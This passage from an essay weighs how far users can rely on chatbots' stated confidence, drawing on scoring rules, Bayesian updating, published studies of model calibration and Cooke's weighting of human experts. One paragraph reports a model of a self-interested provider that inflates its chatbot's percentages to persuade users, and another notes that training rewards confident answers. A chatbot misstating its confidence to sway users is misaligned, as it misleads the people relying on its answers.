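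The user has to apply the threshold, because models don't reliably adjust to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models either answer a question or abstain, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. Varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 made no significant difference to their stated confidence or to how often they abstained. A bookkeeper who tells a chatbot that errors carry a large fine, and that it should answer only if it is sure enough, may get the same answers as one who doesn't mention a fine.

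Sometimes the user can also discard an answer without checking it. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that the best policy then has two thresholds. The user accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and properly checks the rest. The paper used easily obtained signals such as agreement among a model's repeated attempts, but the same reasoning applies to stated confidence. On mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, the method was about as reliable as checking everything and took much less work.

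### Proper scores as mixtures of decisions

The table also shows what a Brier score measures. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) proved that proper scoring rules are mixtures of simple decisions like these, each with its own threshold. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds up the result step by step.

This calculation uses one threshold, t, and includes only avoidable losses. If an error wastes ten minutes, relying on a wrong answer wastes eight minutes more than checking it would have, and checking a right answer wastes two. Divided by ten, these losses are 0.8 and 0.2, which are t and 1 − t. The same holds for any threshold if the losses are divided by the loss from an error.

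Now suppose the user takes a stated confidence of p at face value, without knowing which threshold will apply. The user will rely on the answer if t is below p and check it if t is above p. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is

∫ t dt from 0 to p = p²/2 if the answer is wrong

∫ (1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)²/2 if the answer is right

These are exactly half the Brier penalties, so a user who trusts the model's stated confidence loses, on average, half its Brier score when all thresholds matter equally.

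Other weightings give other scores. Let m(t) be the weight on threshold t, meaning how likely the user is to face it multiplied by how much is then at stake. The penalties become

∫ t m(t) dt from 0 to p if the answer is wrong

∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt from p to 1 if the answer is right

Any non-negative weights produce a proper score, and apart from some uninteresting cases, every proper score can be produced this way. The logarithmic score uses the weights m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which give a threshold of 99% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. Levinstein points out that such weights suit decisions like insuring a house, where it matters a lot whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%. The difference between a 95% and a 99% chance of rain hardly matters when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

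A chatbot user whose checks always take two minutes is closer to the insurance case. A threshold of 80% then means that an error wastes ten minutes, and a threshold of 99% means that it wastes 200. If all thresholds are equally likely, the weight m(t) is proportional to 1/(1 − t). Measured in checks, the penalty is 1 − p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) − p for a wrong one. For this user, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as p approaches 100%, as it does under the logarithmic score.

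Schervish's result also gives Murphy's miscalibration term a practical meaning. For the answers at 95%, trusting the stated figure hurts the user only if the threshold is between 90% and 95%. At a threshold t in that range, the user loses t − 0.90 per answer. Averaging this loss over all thresholds, then doubling it to match the Brier score, gives 0.05², or 0.0025. For the answers at 70%, the same calculation gives 0.25², or 0.0625. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these add up to 0.0265, which is the difference between 0.1795 and 0.153.

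Because the Brier score is an average over thresholds, a forecaster can score well and still leave a particular user worse off. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove this with a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, about events that happen half the time. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.20 beats the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Suppose a user has to bet for or against each event. Betting for it wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while betting against it wins 0.1 if it doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. Always betting for the event earns 0.4 a round on average, but following the forecasts earns only 0.3, because events the forecaster calls impossible happen 20% of the time, which is often enough to make betting for them worthwhile.

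Kleinberg and colleagues also show that calibration gives every user that protection, while no other bounded proper score would. They prove that if a user who trusts forecasts does worse than one who uses the base rate, the gap is at most a small multiple of the calibration error.

### What trusting uncorrected confidence costs

Swap regret measures the loss from trusting forecasts in a given decision. It is how much a user could have gained, in hindsight, by replacing each action with another according to a fixed rule, such as checking every answer they had relied on. If each error wastes 30 minutes, a user who takes stated confidence at face value has a swap regret of 60 minutes per 100 answers, because checking the answers stated with 95% confidence would have cut the total from 260 minutes to 200.

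Swap regret can miss part of the loss because it treats all answers that received the same action alike. When an error loses the user six minutes, the face-value user relies on every answer. Checking them all instead would raise the total loss from 168 minutes to 200, so the swap regret is zero. But reading "70%" as 45% would have saved 52 minutes. Hu and Wu therefore measure how much a user would gain from recalibrated forecasts. That gain is 52 minutes here, 60 when an error loses 30 minutes, and zero when it loses ten. Their calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all possible decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

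Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss is at most twice the expected calibration error and at least its square. For any one decision, the loss may be far smaller. In one of their examples, a forecaster says "40%" on days when the chance of rain is 20% and "60%" on days when it is 80%. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing by believing the forecasts.

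For someone who either relies on an answer or checks it, the loss per answer cannot exceed the expected calibration error multiplied by the time an error wastes. The chatbot's calibration error is 0.13, so if an error wastes 30 minutes, the limit is 3.9 minutes per answer, and the actual loss is 0.6 minutes.

Tiny errors in forecasts can also ruin every decision. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. These forecasts are almost the same as saying "50%" every day, which would be perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds 50% will be wrong every day, while someone who has kept a record of the forecasts and the weather can see the pattern and choose correctly.

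In a starker case from Levinstein, Alice knows that Bob is always certain of falsehoods. She should never adopt his opinion, which is as inaccurate as an opinion can be, but hearing it is as good as learning the truth because she can believe the opposite. Levinstein gives separate formulas for the value of adopting someone's opinion and the value of hearing it. Users who take a chatbot's confidence at face value adopt it, while those who weight it by track record only hear it.

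This distinction also matters because a company might inflate its chatbot's percentages. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) models a provider that has its own interests, whose users believe its forecasts, and that can get away with only a small calibration error. In the main case studied, the provider does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and reporting those in between accurately. A user can correct for a steady exaggeration of this kind with a track record, but the record doesn't protect against a distortion that the provider introduces later.

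### Combining the chatbot's confidence with the user's own opinion

The 90% in the record is the right estimate for a user who knows nothing else about the answer. A bookkeeper usually does know something, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine that with the stated confidence. The simplest version uses odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

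The old odds are the user's opinion after reading the answer but before looking at the percentage. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the chatbot states that percentage when it is right than when it is wrong. In the record, 54 of the 72 right answers came with "95%", and so did 6 of the 28 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a stated 95% is therefore

(54/72) / (6/28) = 3.5

For a stated 70%, the likelihood ratio is (18/72) / (22/28), or about 0.32. A user who knows only the base rate starts with odds of 72 to 28 that an answer is correct. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives 9 to 1, which matches the 90% accuracy in the record. Multiplying them by 0.32 gives about 9 to 11, which matches the 45%.

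Now suppose the question is about an obscure rule and the bookkeeper gives the answer only a 50% chance of being right. If the chatbot states 95% confidence, that chance rises to 78%. If the bookkeeper half remembers the rule and starts at 90%, a stated confidence of 70% lowers that to 74%. With a threshold of 80%, the bookkeeper should check the answer in both cases, even though the chatbot stated 95% in the first and the bookkeeper was fairly sure in the second.

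People who can't put exact numbers on their opinions can use limits instead. Good regarded partly ordered probabilities as more fundamental than exact ones, and noted that people can combine "at least this much" judgements in the same way as exact ones. If the bookkeeper gives the answer at least a 60% chance of being right, and the likelihood ratio is at least 2, the new odds are at least 3 to 1, or a probability of at least 75%.

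### When both opinions rest on the same evidence

Multiplying the odds by 3.5 is correct only if the chatbot's confidence adds to what the user already knows. Suppose the bookkeeper is 90% sure because of an online article, and the chatbot states 95% because it found the same article. The chance that the answer is right is still 90%, but a bookkeeper who multiplies anyway gets 97%. If an error would lose the bookkeeper 30 minutes and checking takes two, the bookkeeper will now rely on the answer and lose three minutes on average. Without the chatbot's percentage, the bookkeeper would have checked.

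Strictly, the ratio in Bayes' rule should cover only cases where the user has this same evidence. It is how often the chatbot would state 95% when its answer is right, divided by how often it would do so when its answer is wrong. In the example, this ratio is 1. The figure of 3.5 comes from all the answers, so it is accurate only if the chatbot's confidence is unrelated to the user's evidence, both among right answers and among wrong ones.

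*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who double-count evidence they share with an AI, such as a doctor who adds a patient's test results to an AI recommendation that already takes them into account. The paper splits the benefit of AI advice into the value it adds to what the person already knows, which is never negative, and a penalty for using it badly. If the person and the AI share little of their evidence, the advice helps despite the double counting. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. When the overlap is large, having the person decide with AI advice is never the best option, so either the person or the AI should decide alone.

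A record can deal with double counting if it includes the user's own opinion. Suppose the bookkeeper also noted whether they expected each of the 60 answers given at 95%. They expected 40, of which 38 were right, and didn't expect the other 20, of which 16 were right. The bookkeeper can then read "95%" as 95% for an expected answer and as 80% for an unexpected one, without assuming anything about shared evidence. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a general measure of this kind, which captures the value AI predictions add to the information already in people's own decisions. The drawback is that splitting the record leaves fewer answers in each group.

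### The meaning of each percentage has to be known

Good's theorem is about expected payoffs, calculated from the user's own probabilities. A user who is wrong about what "95%" means will still expect to gain from it, and may lose. The decomposition of the Brier score shows how wrong the user can afford to be. For each stated confidence c, let r(c) be the user's estimate of the chance of being right and a(c) the true chance. The expected Brier score of the estimates is

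outcome uncertainty − resolution + average of (r(c) − a(c))²

As with face-value reliance, using confidence beats blanket discounting on this measure exactly when the average squared error of the estimates is smaller than the resolution. In the 100-answer example, resolution is 0.0486, so the estimates can have a typical (root-mean-square) error of up to 22 percentage points. For the forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected on open conjectures, the limit was 10 points, and the stated chances were off by 52. The better the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones, the rougher the estimates of what they mean can be before ignoring the percentages becomes the better policy.

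Users estimate the true chances from a limited number of checked answers, which can easily mislead them. Suppose the record has only ten answers at 95% confidence. If the model is actually right 90% of the time at that level, there is a 35% chance that all ten were right. The user would then read "95%" as certainty and stop checking those answers even when an error would waste 30 minutes, losing a minute on each one.

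Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an extreme example. A perfectly calibrated forecaster states probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds, to so many decimal places that no figure occurs twice. The record then contains only one outcome for each figure, however long it is. Replacing each figure with its share of right answers turns it into 0% or 100%, which fits the record perfectly but is useless for new forecasts. A user who replaced each new forecast with the outcome of the closest old one would get a Brier score of about 0.48, worse than the 0.24 from taking the forecasts at face value. Rounding the forecasts into groups that contain many cases each solves the problem.

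A user could also ask for a policy that is sure to help, even without knowing exactly how the AI's reports relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how demanding that is. In their basic model, a person and an AI each estimate some quantity with normally distributed errors, and the person's aim is to minimize squared error. If the person knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any relevant information that isn't already in the person's own estimate is useful. If not, let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person considers possible, γ the highest covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and s the share of the variance in the person's own estimates that is noise. A policy that gives the AI positive weight and is sure to help exists only if

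γ < δs

The condition holds if δ is positive and the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If they tend to go the same way, the AI has to be more informative, or the person less accurate, for the condition to hold. In forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models tended to go the same way. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed weakened this tendency but did not consistently remove it.

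Even a long and carefully grouped record covers only answers the chatbot has already given. Schervish distinguishes between finding out who has forecast better and deciding who will forecast better, and warns that a method that suits one may not suit the other. Inferring from 54 right answers out of 60 that the next answer has a 90% chance of being right assumes that the next question resembles the old ones and that the chatbot has not changed.

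## The case for believing a model's doubts but not its assurances

Most people who use a chatbot have no record of its past answers. They can use a simpler rule that borrows from both of the other positions, treating low stated confidence as a warning and high stated confidence as no evidence that the answer is right. The bookkeeper would look up any answer marked "40%" and treat an answer marked "95%" like one with no percentage.

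The way developers train chatbots gives some reason to believe a model's doubts but not its assurances. Training tends to reward high confidence whether or not the answer is right, so a doubt expressed despite that pressure may deserve some of the credit that courts give to statements people make against their own interest. But training could also teach a model to hedge on sensitive topics, such as medicine, regardless of how likely its answer is to be right.

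### The study by Cash and colleagues

Psychologist Trent Cash similarly suggests that users ask chatbots how confident they are when a question is important, according to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. A chatbot's stated confidence may be inaccurate, but if it is low, that is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

The advice came with a study, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with people on five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, guessing what quick sketches depicted, and answering two sets of trivia questions that were hard or impossible to look up. One question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). The models ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in late 2023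 to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 in March 2025.

People and models rated their confidence in each answer. In the sketch game, they also estimated their total score out of 20, once before the main round and once after it, without learning which guesses were right. The averages were:

| | Expected score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
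| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

After playing the game, people estimated their scores more accurately, but both models estimated theirs less accurately. Gemini got about one sketch in 20 right and then estimated its score at 14. Haiku's estimates, however, improved after both trivia tasks.

These totals are a good reason to distrust assurances, but the rule concerns individual answers, and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did. Across 28 comparisons, the models did better in 10, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. Even Gemini's confidence in individual sketches had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.79 for people, although Gemini's figure rests on only about 28 right guesses out of 600.

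The study gives less support to the other half of the rule, that users should believe a model's doubts. On the first trivia task, Haiku's AUROC was 0.48, so its doubts were no better than chance at picking out errors. AUROC also combines doubts and assurances, so even a high value would not show that doubts are more informative. Cash's advice is a reasonable inference from the study, but the study did not test it. In the Psychonomic Society's podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Cash's coauthor Daniel Oppenheimer is more pessimistic about getting useful doubts at all. Oppenheimer argues that telling a model to flag questions it can't answer may not help if it can't identify those questions.

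Companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025 and Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 in February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A reply on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 1.5 flash retirement date*, gave September 2025 as the scheduled end for a version of the model that played the sketch game. Cash and colleagues saw no clear improvement over a year and a half of new versions, but later models may still behave differently.

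### When only doubts are informative

Likelihood ratios show when the rule is right. Take a chatbot that states high confidence on 92 of 100 answers, of which 68 are right and 24 wrong. It states low confidence on the other 8, of which 4 are right and 4 wrong. In all, 72 answers are right and 28 wrong, so the likelihood ratios are

high confidence: (68/72) / (24/28) = 1.10

low confidence: (4/72) / (4/28) = 0.39

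A ratio of 1 would leave the user's opinion unchanged. Overall, 72% of answers are right. That chance rises to only 74% when the model states high confidence, and falls to 50% when it states low confidence.

As with the small models that stated 95% for nearly everything, assurances add little here because doubts are so rare. If a share ℓ of the answers come with low confidence, and accuracy on them is d below the base rate, then accuracy on the others must be above it by

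ℓd / (1 − ℓ)

Here ℓ is 8% and d is 22 percentage points, which gives 1.9 points. The rule is, strictly speaking, inconsistent, because if a doubt is evidence that an answer is wrong, the absence of a doubt must be evidence that it is right. But when doubts are rare, that evidence is so weak that ignoring it makes almost no difference.

A user who reads low confidence as 50% and everything else as 72% gets 92% of the improvement in Brier score that full track-record weighting would bring over blanket discounting. With two levels of confidence, the fraction of the improvement this rule keeps always equals the share of answers given high confidence, so it would keep only 60% for the earlier chatbot that stated 95% on 60 answers and 70% on 40.

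Some real models fit the pattern closely. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave four models 237 questions from China's licensing exam for nurses and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. If 8 or more counts as high, GPT-4o was highly confident on 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The likelihood ratios are therefore 1.05 for high confidence and 0.11 for low. For the other three, the ratios were 1.04 to 1.09 for high confidence and 0.08 to 0.28 for low.

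GPT-4o's doubts were good warnings but rare. It doubted only five answers, and four of them were wrong. Across all four systems, low confidence flagged only 18 of 224 errors. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found the same weakness in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A statistical model based on their confidence and question order recognized more than 99% of the right answers but at most 1.9% of the wrong ones. A user who follows the rule with models like these will still miss nearly all their errors, and must use the base rate to judge whether that is acceptable.

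### When assurances are informative too

Models whose stated confidence varies more can give useful assurances. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 diagnosed 200 patients from photographs and clinical notes. Each patient had one of four blistering diseases of the mouth. The models also rated their confidence as low (below 50%), moderate (50% to 79%) or high (80% or more). The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

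| Stated confidence | Claude: right answers | Claude: likelihood ratio | Gemini: right answers | Gemini: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 18 | 0.02 | no answers | none |
| Moderate | 92 of 94 | 4.0 | 52 of 72 | 0.42 |
| High | 88 of 88 | no errors | 120 of 128 | 2.4 |

Claude expressed doubt about 14 of its 16 wrong diagnoses. The absence of a doubt was also informative, raising the chance that a diagnosis was right from 92% to 99%. Suppose a clinic will act on a diagnosis without further tests only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the clinic treats Claude's assurances as no evidence, it will give each of the 182 diagnoses without a doubt a 92% chance of being right, and will test all those patients to find two errors.

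Moderate confidence was reassuring from Claude but a warning from Gemini. Gemini never reported low confidence, so a user who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed all 28 of its errors. Treating moderate confidence as a doubt would have caught 20 of them. The same policy applied to Claude would have meant checking 94 more answers to catch two more errors. The rule therefore needs a different cut-off between doubts and assurances for each of these two models.

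### When doubts are worthless

The rule is backwards for a model that hedges nearly everything. A chatbot with the same base rate of 72% might state low confidence on 92 of 100 answers, 65 of them right, and high confidence on the other 8, 7 of them right. The likelihood ratio of its doubts is 0.94 and that of its assurances is 2.7. A user who followed the rule would check 92 answers and ignore the 8 assurances, the only reports that carried much information.

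*A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* reports this tendency in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which consistently gave medium confidence on treatment decisions for a hip condition, even when it was right. The likelihood ratio of a doubt can't be lower than the share of right answers that come with a doubt. If a model hedges on 90% of its right answers, its doubts have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.9, even if it hedges on every wrong answer too.

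Low confidence can also reflect something other than the risk of error. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, GPT-4o looked for fractures in X-rays of children's wrists. It gave high confidence to most "yes" answers and low confidence to most "no" answers, as if the number were another way of giving the answer. Its average confidence was 56 when it was right and 65 when it was wrong, so low confidence would have been a poor warning of error.

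Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that when models could later choose to stand by an answer or abstain, their stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Adjusting the internal activity linked to stated confidence in one model, Gemma 4, also changed how often it abstained. This suggests that a stated doubt is mainly a sign that the model would withhold the answer if it could. The doubt is a useful warning only to the extent that the model withholds wrong answers more often than right ones.

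### How much checking a doubt deserves

Even where doubts are good warnings, the rule doesn't tell a user how much effort to spend on them. As with the earlier threshold, a check is worth at most the chance of an error multiplied by the time the error would waste. If an error would waste an hour, an answer with a 50% chance of being right justifies up to 30 minutes of checking. A low-confidence answer as unreliable as Claude's low-confidence diagnoses would justify up to 47 minutes, and one as reliable as its moderate-confidence diagnoses would justify little more than one minute. Taking the model's stated confidence literally doesn't solve this, because models can overstate their doubts. Michael and colleagues found substantial underconfidence on easy tests.

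A fixed confidence cut-off for checking answers doesn't work well either. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical questions and found that the average calibration error was more than three times as large in social and preventive medicine as in dermatology. They suggest that low confidence could prompt a human review, but conclude that no single threshold suits every use, because a threshold that catches more errors also holds back more right answers.

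### Whether the rule needs a record after all

Before following the rule, a user has to know which kind of model is answering, and knowing the brand is not enough. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* tested models on extracting details from 43 scientific papers. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.767 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.620 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The case for discounting a model's assurances needs little evidence. Without checking any answers, a user can count how often the model expresses doubt. If it doubts 8 answers out of 100 and its overall accuracy is 72%, accuracy on the other 92 can't exceed 72/92, or 78%, even if every doubted answer is wrong. This model's assurances can therefore add at most six percentage points, and a rough guess at overall accuracy is enough to estimate that limit. The user should ask for confidence in the same way each time, since *Measurement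 Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence depends on the format of the request. The paper advises against using stated confidence alone to decide which answers to accept. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agreed had about twice the resolution, at roughly ten times the cost.

Believing a model's doubts, unlike discounting its assurances, does require checked answers. Counting the doubts can show that they are rare enough to be strong warnings, but only checking the answers can show that doubts fall on wrong answers more often than on right ones. Someone who heeds the doubts without a track record is guessing that they work more like GPT-4o's on the nursing exam than like its doubts on the wrist X-rays. I think that guess is sensible for a model that rarely expresses doubt,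 because a few needless checks take little effort.

 

A user who follows this rule checks the doubted answers and learns how often they are wrong, but never checks the assured ones. The user therefore can't tell whether the assured answers are right more often, or whether their accuracy has fallen since the model's last update. To find out, the user has to check some of the assured answers too and record the results for both kinds.

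## What the weighting of human experts shows

People who consult human experts have kept records of this kind since the late 1980s. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for questions that existing data cannot settle, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. European and American regulators used it to study nuclear safety in the 1990s, and it guided decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during a volcanic eruption that began in 1995. The method weights experts by their past performance but never corrects their figures. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, warn that engineers tend to take "calibration" to mean adjusting an expert like a faulty instrument. Weighting an AI model's stated confidence by its track record does make that adjustment, so the history of the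 classical model bears mainly on the narrower question of whether past performance is a good guide to whom to trust.

### From seed questions to weights

An expert in a classical-model study answers both the questions the study is meant to answer and a set of seed questions, usually about ten. The seed questions come from the expert's own field, and the analyst knows their answers or will soon learn them. For each unknown quantity, the expert gives three figures, which the true value should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These figures mark off four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

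Statistical accuracy compares these percentages with what happened. Let N be the number of seed questions, p the promised share for an interval, and s the share of true values that fell in it. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × (sum over intervals of s ln(s/p))

and then works out how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck. (A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives an approximate answer.) That probability is the expert's statistical accuracy. Suppose that for Expert A, one, four, four and one of the ten true values fall in the four intervals. T is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. For Expert B the counts are three, two, two and three, so six true values lie outside a range that should have missed only one. T is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018.

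The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes a background range wide enough to hold every expert's figures and the true value, with 10% added at each end. Let r be the fraction of that range that an interval takes up. Then

information = average over questions of (sum over intervals of p ln(p/r))

If the background range runs from 0 to 100 and Expert A typically answers 20, 50 and 80, A's information score is 0.23. If Expert B typically answers 45, 50 and 55, B's score is 1.76.

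An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is 0.19 for A and 0.0032 for B. B's answers are almost eight times as informative, yet A gets about 59 times the weight. Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that this is deliberate. Statistical accuracy varies far more between experts than information does, so information mostly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally accurate.

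Finally, the analyst sets a cutoff and gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below it. For each candidate cutoff, the analyst takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of the two scores. This usually leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight.

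### What 49 studies found

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a statistical accuracy above 5%, the usual threshold in a significance test, though most panels included one or two who did. Within a study, the best and worst experts' scores generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. The questions came from the experts' own fields, so chatbots are not alone in expressing more certainty than their knowledge supports.

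These differences between experts were largely real rather than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts were interchangeable, we would expect the real panel's average statistical accuracy to exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

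Cooke and colleagues tested whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, improves predictions. Researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions that matter, so they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. With ten seed questions there are 45 ways to make this split, and they averaged the results over all of them. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on the product of statistical accuracy and information in 42 of the 49 studies. Its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, so its advantage came from giving narrower distributions, which score higher on information.

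I think this victory is weaker than 42 out of 49 makes it look. The combinations were scored by the same product that sets the weights, and someone who mainly wants a range that reliably contains the truth might reasonably prefer the equal-weight result. A fairer measure is how close the combined median came to the true value, since the weights do not directly reward that. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used the average of the experts' medians as a baseline. Performance-weighted distributions improved on it by 65%, and equally weighted distributions by 46%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions instead of single figures, which requires no track record.

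The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets asked 20 experts 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these versions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate the method but not any specific set of weights.

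### The dispute with the critics

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights, and whether it encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. To test performance, Clemen took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, set the weights on the others and predicted the missing one. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine studies, and nine or more wins would happen by chance about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock pickers never seem to beat.

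Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a single question biases the test. Experts who did badly on that question gain weight when it is removed from their record, and the test then scores the experts' combined judgment on that same question. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke calculated a 0.0012 probability of this happening by chance, but the calculation treats the two comparisons from each study as independent.

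Colson and Cooke describe two further tests by Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time. Performance weighting did significantly better than equal weighting across 28 studies, but the difference was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that nobody had reported checking Lin and Cheng's code against the standard software, and that some of the values it produced differed greatly from published ones.

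Bolger and Rowe argued more generally in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because valid measures of expertise are so hard to construct. Cooke replied, in a 2015 paper with the same title, that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe called for experimental evidence in a rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015). Results from the shuffling test have since addressed part of their argument by showing that seed questions measure something that persists from one question to the next, though not that concentrating weight on one or two people is the best way to use that measurement.

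### Honest experts and useful ones

Clemen's question about honesty concerns propriety, which means that experts score best by reporting their true probabilities. The classical model scores a set of answers together, which can reward dishonest ones. Suppose an expert is sure of the answers to ten seed questions and gives narrow ranges that all contain the true values, with five values above the expert's median and five below. The expert's statistical accuracy is 0.55, because a calibrated expert's ranges should sometimes miss. The expert could raise it to 0.83 by deliberately getting two answers wrong, one too high and one too low.

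Nane and Cooke answer that the weights are proper in a different sense. Over a long enough series of questions, experts do best by reporting their true average probabilities, provided the method has a cutoff. That guarantee offers little assurance when there are only ten questions. But a user who privately scores a chatbot gives it no incentive to cheat, so this part of the dispute matters less for language models.

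Nane and Cooke argue that ordinary proper scores reward honesty without rewarding quality. In their example, two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95%, 100 times each. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second forecaster's percentages are badly wrong, yet that forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17 on the modern scale.

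Nane and Cooke regard this as a defect of the Brier score. I think the score gives the right result for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster almost always knows whether it will rain but states it with too little confidence. Anyone who has the forecaster's track record could read every forecast below 50% as 1% and every other forecast as 99%, which would bring the Brier score down to 0.01. The classical model would give this forecaster almost no weight, because it scores experts on their uncorrected figures.

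### Seed questions with a common cause

The formula for statistical accuracy assumes that each seed question is a separate piece of evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined what happens when that assumption fails. In a study of political violence, for example, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would have pushed all eight true values above the experts' medians, and each expert would have seemed to make eight mistakes instead of one.

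Calleo estimated that the 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In two other studies, 18 seed questions were equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and 20 to about 11. These estimates depend on assumptions about which questions are related, and other reasonable assumptions give 8 to 15 for the political violence study. In simulations with 100 strongly related seed questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should have failed only 5% of them.

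This makes the poor record of human experts look slightly better. Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 5%. If related questions had halved the real amount of evidence, the figure would be 53%. But when Calleo used corrected scores to set weights in simulations, the combined forecasts were about as good as before or slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for everyone, but the lowest scores mostly went to the weakest experts.

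The same simulations suggest that the cutoff does more harm than good. Weights without a cutoff reduced forecasting error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weighting, while weights with an optimized cutoff gained little or nothing. Cooke acknowledged in 2008 that some practitioners set the cutoff low enough to keep every expert, and that this had worked well even though it did not fit the theory.

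### Weighting language models by their scores

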